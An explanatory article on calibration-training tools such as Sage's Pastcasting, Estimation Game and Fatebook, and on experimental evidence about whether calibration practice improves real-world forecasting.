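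Researchers now use the same method to test AI forecasters. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which the company FutureSearch has AI systems forecast 1,907 resolved questions. The systems can search only a frozen copy of the internet, so they can't look up the answers. A frozen copy would also be a better search tool for people than Vantage Search, but people could still remember the answers.

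Opinions of Pastcasting were favourable, but most came from people who had used it little. One thought it would make him more "genre-savvy", and said he would use it for an hour a day if he were spending lots of time forecasting. The user who had trouble with deadlines also found the tool hard to use, and wasn't sure it taught him more than making many forecasts elsewhere. Another recommended it to anyone who wanted to improve quickly at medium- or long-term forecasting, but said he had barely used it since the announcement. He wanted a review by a heavy user or by Sage itself.

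### The Estimation Game

Sage added the Estimation Game in February 2023 and described it in *Announcing the first monthly Estimation Game*. Each game has ten Fermi questions. Players estimate the answers by breaking each unknown number into parts that are easier to guess.

Sage's example is the number of piano tuners in New York. A player might guess that the city has 3 million households, that one in 20 has a piano, and that owners have their pianos tuned once a year. That makes 150,000 tunings a year. A tuner who does four a day, 250 days a year, does 1,000, so the city needs about 150 tuners. Each guess could easily be wrong by half, but some will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out.

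A game takes 10 to 40 minutes, depending on how much the players discuss. They can play alone or in a group, working in their heads, on paper or with software that handles uncertain quantities. *Play the Estimation Game to Improve your Decision-Making Abilities*, a notice on an effective altruist website, describes the group version. People form teams of two to five, with one member of each signing in. The teams answer about ten questions in two rounds, and a leaderboard compares them with others in the room and around the world.

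The announcement and the notice say that teams win points for good estimates but don't explain how the game scores an answer. Players therefore can't tell from them how much better it is to be wrong by a factor of two than by a factor of ten.

A player from outside the United States objected that a question about Californian zip codes gave Americans a large advantage. He didn't know how many digits a zip code has, though he got the question right. Sage responded by inviting suggestions for questions that would suit people around the world.

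The most common complaint was that all three tools required users to sign in with a Google account. One user pointed out that the site could save people's progress in their browsers instead, and he was happy to give up his place on the leaderboard. Another thought a site that asked Google for people's real names should at least have a clear privacy policy.

### Who has used the site

Sage tried the Estimation Game with groups in London before the launch and gave organisers instructions for running it as a ready-made event. It planned to pilot special versions at EAGx Nordics, a regional effective altruism conference, and perhaps at another in Cambridge. It does not appear to have published attendance or results for either conference. Later games had themes, including AI, nuclear risk, animal welfare and the broad sweep of history. Luise, who made another calibration game, recommends the Estimation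 Game to effective altruists as "excellent", alongside Calibrate Your Judgment.

*Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, Sage's 2025 application on the charity fundraising website Manifund, is the best place to look for evidence of wider use. It gives no user numbers for Quantified Intuitions and names no course or fellowship that assigns it. The audience figures it reports, about 15,000 mailing list subscribers and 1.6 million views of Twitter posts in a year, are for AI Digest, a separate Sage project that explains what AI can do. The AI safety and governance courses it lists, including those by BlueDot and Arcadia Impact, also use material from AI Digest.

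In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Sage $550,000 to develop and maintain its forecasting tools (*Sage Software Tools for Forecasting*). The grant covered Quantified Intuitions and a newer tool, Fatebook.

### Fatebook, AI Digest and the AI Village

Fatebook is for recording predictions about one's own life and work. The user types a prediction and a probability, and later gets an email reminder to record whether it came true. The site builds up a track record, including a Brier score. Adam Binks, who ran Sage's forecasting projects and had earlier worked at Clearer Thinking, announced the web version on July 11, 2023, under his forum name, Binksmith.

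Fatebook avoids the problem of transfer because people practise on the questions they care about, but they get feedback only when the outcomes are known. Fatebook could still reveal the kind of over-optimism about timing that GiveWell found in its own forecasts.

There is slightly more evidence that organisations tried Fatebook. Sage thanked teams at 80,000 Hours, EA Cambridge, the forecasting group Samotsvety and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, for testing a version that works inside the chat program Slack. A commenter on *Fatebook for Slack* had already started using it at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. In *Fatebook*, Sage also hoped that participants in introductory courses, including one on AI safety, would make predictions with the tool, but it didn't report that any course had done this.

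Sage has since put much of its effort into AI. It started AI Digest in October 2023 and later added the AI Village, a live project in which different AI models work in the same environment on shared goals. Binks led the forecasting projects until about January 2025. That June, Sage said in its application that he still helped maintain Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions, while another team looked for ways to use AI to help people reason.

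In mid-2026, Sage's donation page, *Sage Future*, still listed Quantified Intuitions among its projects, though the summary at the top named only Fatebook and AI Digest. Sage does not appear to have said in 2026 whether anyone still fixes bugs in Quantified Intuitions or writes new questions for it.

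## Whether the practice improves judgment elsewhere

An hour of trivia could improve someone's calibration on similar trivia, on questions with a different subject or format, or on real-world forecasts. Critch hoped for some improvement in all three, while Open Philanthropy mainly wanted better forecasts.

### Two kinds of feedback and the early experiments

Calibration training can give people outcome feedback on each answer, performance feedback on their overall record, or both. Suppose you give ten answers at 80% confidence and get six right. Outcome feedback shows whether each answer was right, but no single result can show that 80% was too high, since well-calibrated people also get some of these answers wrong. Performance feedback compares your six right answers with the eight you should have expected. You could make that comparison from outcome feedback only if you kept count.

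Much of the hope for performance feedback goes back to *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. People who improve this fast have probably learned a simple correction, such as saying 80% where they used to say 90%, which helps only on tasks where they would otherwise make the same mistake.

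Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared this kind of feedback with ordinary teaching. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, some students spent a few minutes with an experimenter reviewing a graph of their calibration. The experimenter warned them against using extreme percentages without good reason and had them repeat the advice. Others heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a control group got no training. All the students then judged 100 new slides. The table gives their average overconfidence in percentage points, with negative numbers for underconfidence.

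| Group | Hard slides, before | Hard slides, after | Easy slides, before | Easy slides, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 18.8 | 10.6 | 4.2 | −2.2 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 | 18.4 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| No training | 18.8 | 16.8 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by about 6 points more than no training did. It made the students slightly underconfident on the easy slides, but the difference from the control group could easily be due to chance. These students had mostly stopped using 0% and 100%, and gave most of their answers between 30% and 70%. They got no better at telling which works were from the later period, so their resolution did not improve.

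The lecture did improve resolution, and it raised the share of hard slides that students judged correctly from 57% to 71%. But on the easy slides, their confidence rose more than their accuracy. So a course in a subject can make people more accurate and more overconfident at the same time.

Outcome feedback has had less consistent results. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on later questions, while the rest remained overconfident. In another experiment, by Stankov and Crawford, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that outcome feedback helps to the extent that people learn from it how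 well they are doing.

### The same kind of question

Most training that has reduced overconfidence required long sessions with an experienced instructor, so it can't easily reach many people. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, that tested a less demanding method. Participants chose which of two cities had more people and said how confident they were.

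The outcome feedback group learned after every question whether they had been right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. The performance feedback group got the same information, plus a score after every question and, after each block, whether they were overconfident or underconfident overall. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group, even though everyone practised on the same kind of question they were tested on.

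This result counts against two of the apps. The scores came from the Practical rule in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. Calibrate Your Judgment uses this rule, and the Credence Calibration Game's rule is equivalent to it on questions with two options. The experiments were also large. If the three groups were about equal in size, the second experiment had a better than 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation.

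However, participants only compared cities, while the apps cover many subjects. Calibrate Your Judgment also has interval questions, on which people tend to be much more overconfident. Martin and Mandel found that people with a habit of actively open-minded thinking, which includes looking for evidence against their own views, were better calibrated overall but didn't improve more than others during the experiment.

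### Another kind of question

Hubbard Decision Research, the firm whose webinar had impressed Muehlhauser, also sells a three-to-four-hour online course. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested the course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The Canadian government bought the course at the normal price, and neither researcher had financial ties to the firm.

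The course has six video modules and six tests, with 200 general knowledge questions in all. Half are true-or-false statements, and half ask for a 90% interval. Trainees get both outcome and performance feedback, and learn to answer in four steps:

1. Make a first estimate. For an interval, start with a range that is far too wide.
2. Imagine the choice that Critch describes, between betting on the answer and spinning a wheel, and adjust the confidence until neither looks better. For an interval, apply the same test to each bound and move the bound instead.
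3. Assume the answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.
4. Make any correction that the feedback on earlier tests recommended.

About a week before the course and again a couple of days after it, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and 20 interval questions about city populations. The course used the same formats, but its questions covered a much wider range of subjects.

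On the interval questions, the analysts began very overconfident and improved a great deal. The effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, was d = 1.17. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 88% of the analysts became less overconfident. On the true-or-false questions, they began underconfident and became more so, with an effect size of 0.37. Under the same assumption, about 64% became more underconfident.

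Kelly and Mandel conclude that the analysts had learned to be less confident but had not become better judges of their own knowledge. Lowering every confidence rating by 10 percentage points would perfectly calibrate someone who says 80% when they are right 70% of the time, but it would double the error of someone who says 70% when they are right 80% of the time. Someone who had learned to recognise how much they knew would lower their confidence in the first case and raise it in the second.

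The analysts' true-or-false answers were right 80% of the time before the course and 76% afterwards, a drop that may be due to chance. Their underconfidence grew, so their average confidence must have fallen by more than 4 percentage points.

Kelly and Mandel also point out that the analysts who improved most on one format did not tend to improve most on the other, as they might have if both gains had come from a single skill. This is weaker evidence, because luck strongly affects a person's score on 20 questions and could hide a real relationship between the two gains.

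The course pushes people towards lower confidence. It states several times that trainees are probably overconfident, and its examples focus on that mistake. Starting with very wide intervals and imagining reasons for being wrong are useful habits for overconfident people, but they can make underconfident people even less confident.

Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research on more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. A course that made analysts still more cautious could make their reports less useful, even if it improved their scores on trivia questions answered with intervals.

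The main weakness of Kelly and Mandel's study is that it had no control group, so some of the change might have come from taking a similar test twice. They reduced this problem by matching the two tests for difficulty or familiarity. In Stone and Opel's study, untrained students became less overconfident by only 2 or 3 points on their second attempt. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the large improvement on intervals, but it might explain some of the smaller change on the true-or-false questions.

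Judging by Kelly and Mandel's averages, the analysts' "90%" intervals contained the true number less than half the time before the course and only about 70% of the time afterwards, so the analysts improved a lot but were still clearly overconfident. Hubbard's own figure, 80% of trainees calibrated after five exercises, is much more favorable.

Hubbard's figure comes from trivia questions, which may be easier than estimating city populations. It also depends on what he counts as calibrated. Trainees learn in the course that a score below 14 out of 20 on intervals probably means they are overconfident, and that calibrated people usually score 17 to 19. Someone whose "90%" intervals contain the answer 70% of the time has about a 61% chance of scoring 14 or more. If Hubbard treats 14 as a pass, many of the trainees he counts as calibrated may be no better calibrated than these analysts.

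### Real forecasts

People can improve at forecasting by practising on forecasts. Stone and Opel describe a study in which Benson and Önkal had people forecast football games. Feedback about their calibration made them less overconfident, though it didn't improve their resolution. But like Shell's geologists, these people practised the same task they were trying to improve at.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) provides the most encouraging evidence that generic practice carries over. In its tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging app training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores.

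The researchers used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad bands by characteristics such as knowledge or experience, then compares trained and untrained people in the same band and leaves out anyone without a match. This makes the comparison fairer, but only for characteristics the researchers measured. If the trained students were keener on forecasting in some way nobody recorded, they might have done better even without the training.

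Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study exploratory and its results a proof of concept. The effect was small, no earlier study had reported anything similar, and they could not yet explain how the app produced it. The benefit came from the harder version of the training, and comparing several versions raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. The result is still important because it is the kind of transfer that the makers of the trivia apps were hoping for.

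The Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies, ran larger and better-controlled experiments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years in which the project randomly assigned forecasters to a course of less than an hour or to no training. Both groups then forecast events such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10% to 12% better in the first two years and 6% to 7% better in the last two.

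But the course taught people to forecast by looking up how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates, using statistical models and revising their forecasts when news arrived. In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used, and their forecasts were most accurate when they had compared the event with similar past ones. Someone predicting whether a government will fall can apply that advice immediately, whereas a trivia player can learn that they are overconfident without learning how to find a better estimate.

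Some of the benefit had little to do with calibration. In the first and third years, trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often, which statistically accounted for part of their advantage. In the first year, a different course, on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, worked just as well.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined overconfidence in the first three years of the same tournaments. Among people who forecast alone, untrained forecasters were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points on average, and trained forecasters by 2.0. Trained forecasters were 1.4 points less confident and right 0.8 points more often, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. Lower confidence helped here because these forecasters were overconfident.

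The course included a quiz in which people stated their confidence and then received feedback, much as in a calibration app. The quiz may have contributed to the result, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of the other lessons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that short forecasting courses help, but weak evidence that practice with trivia does.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide from a behavioural science consultancy, cites the halving of overconfidence as evidence that calibration is trainable. It also reports a review of 56 studies by Gutierrez de Blume, in which teaching people learning strategies improved calibration by a little over half a standard deviation. The most effective methods had learners reflect on their knowledge, for example by explaining the material to themselves. The review is evidence about instruction, not about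 answering quiz questions for points.

### Why the results differ

Longer training does not reliably work better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a benefit from less than half an hour of training, while a course of several hours had mixed effects on the Canadian analysts. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants barely improved over the ten sessions after their first feedback. An app user who has carefully reviewed a few hundred scored answers may already have gained most of the benefit.

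The difficulty of the questions matters more. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the LessWrong survey, part of this pattern came from how the questions were sorted. But Stone and Opel used results from a separate group of students to choose their hard and easy slides, and they still found far more overconfidence on the hard ones. Performance feedback also helped more on the hard slides, because there was more overconfidence to correct.

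Difficulty may explain why Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a benefit from the more challenging training. Doing badly on hard practice questions teaches people to be less sure, which helps if their real forecasts are overconfident too. The Credence Calibration Game has many deliberately hard questions, so its players may learn the same lesson and apply it to subjects they know well, where they should be more confident.

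A person's starting bias therefore explains much of who benefits. The analysts improved on the format where they were overconfident and got worse on the one where they were underconfident. But starting bias can't easily explain Martin and Mandel's result unless most of their participants were already close to calibrated. Participants far from calibrated in either direction had room to improve, and those in the performance group learned which way they were wrong.

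The best remaining explanation is that scores alone are not enough. In Stone and Opel's study, an experimenter explained each student's graph and told them what to change. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants also discussed their feedback in person. Chang and colleagues found that untrained forecasters who had already spent a year in the tournament, seeing their Brier scores throughout, were no more accurate than untrained newcomers. But those scores often arrived months after the forecasts, so faster feedback might have taught the forecasters more.

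Gruetzemacher and colleagues are the exception, since they found a benefit without expert instructors or teaching materials. Martin and Mandel mention earlier positive findings from training with the Practical rule, and may well mean this study. If both teams used the same rule, the scoring isn't why their results differ. The football study was smaller and found a modest effect, which may have been due to chance. But its training was also harder, and could have taught people something that comparing cities did not.

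Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of the questions in both the training and the test. People who trained on hard questions and only learned to be less confident would then be underconfident on easy ones, while people who learned to judge their own knowledge would raise their confidence. To test the apps directly, researchers could randomly assign people to use an app or spend the same amount of time on something else, then compare the two groups' real forecasts as well as their test answers.
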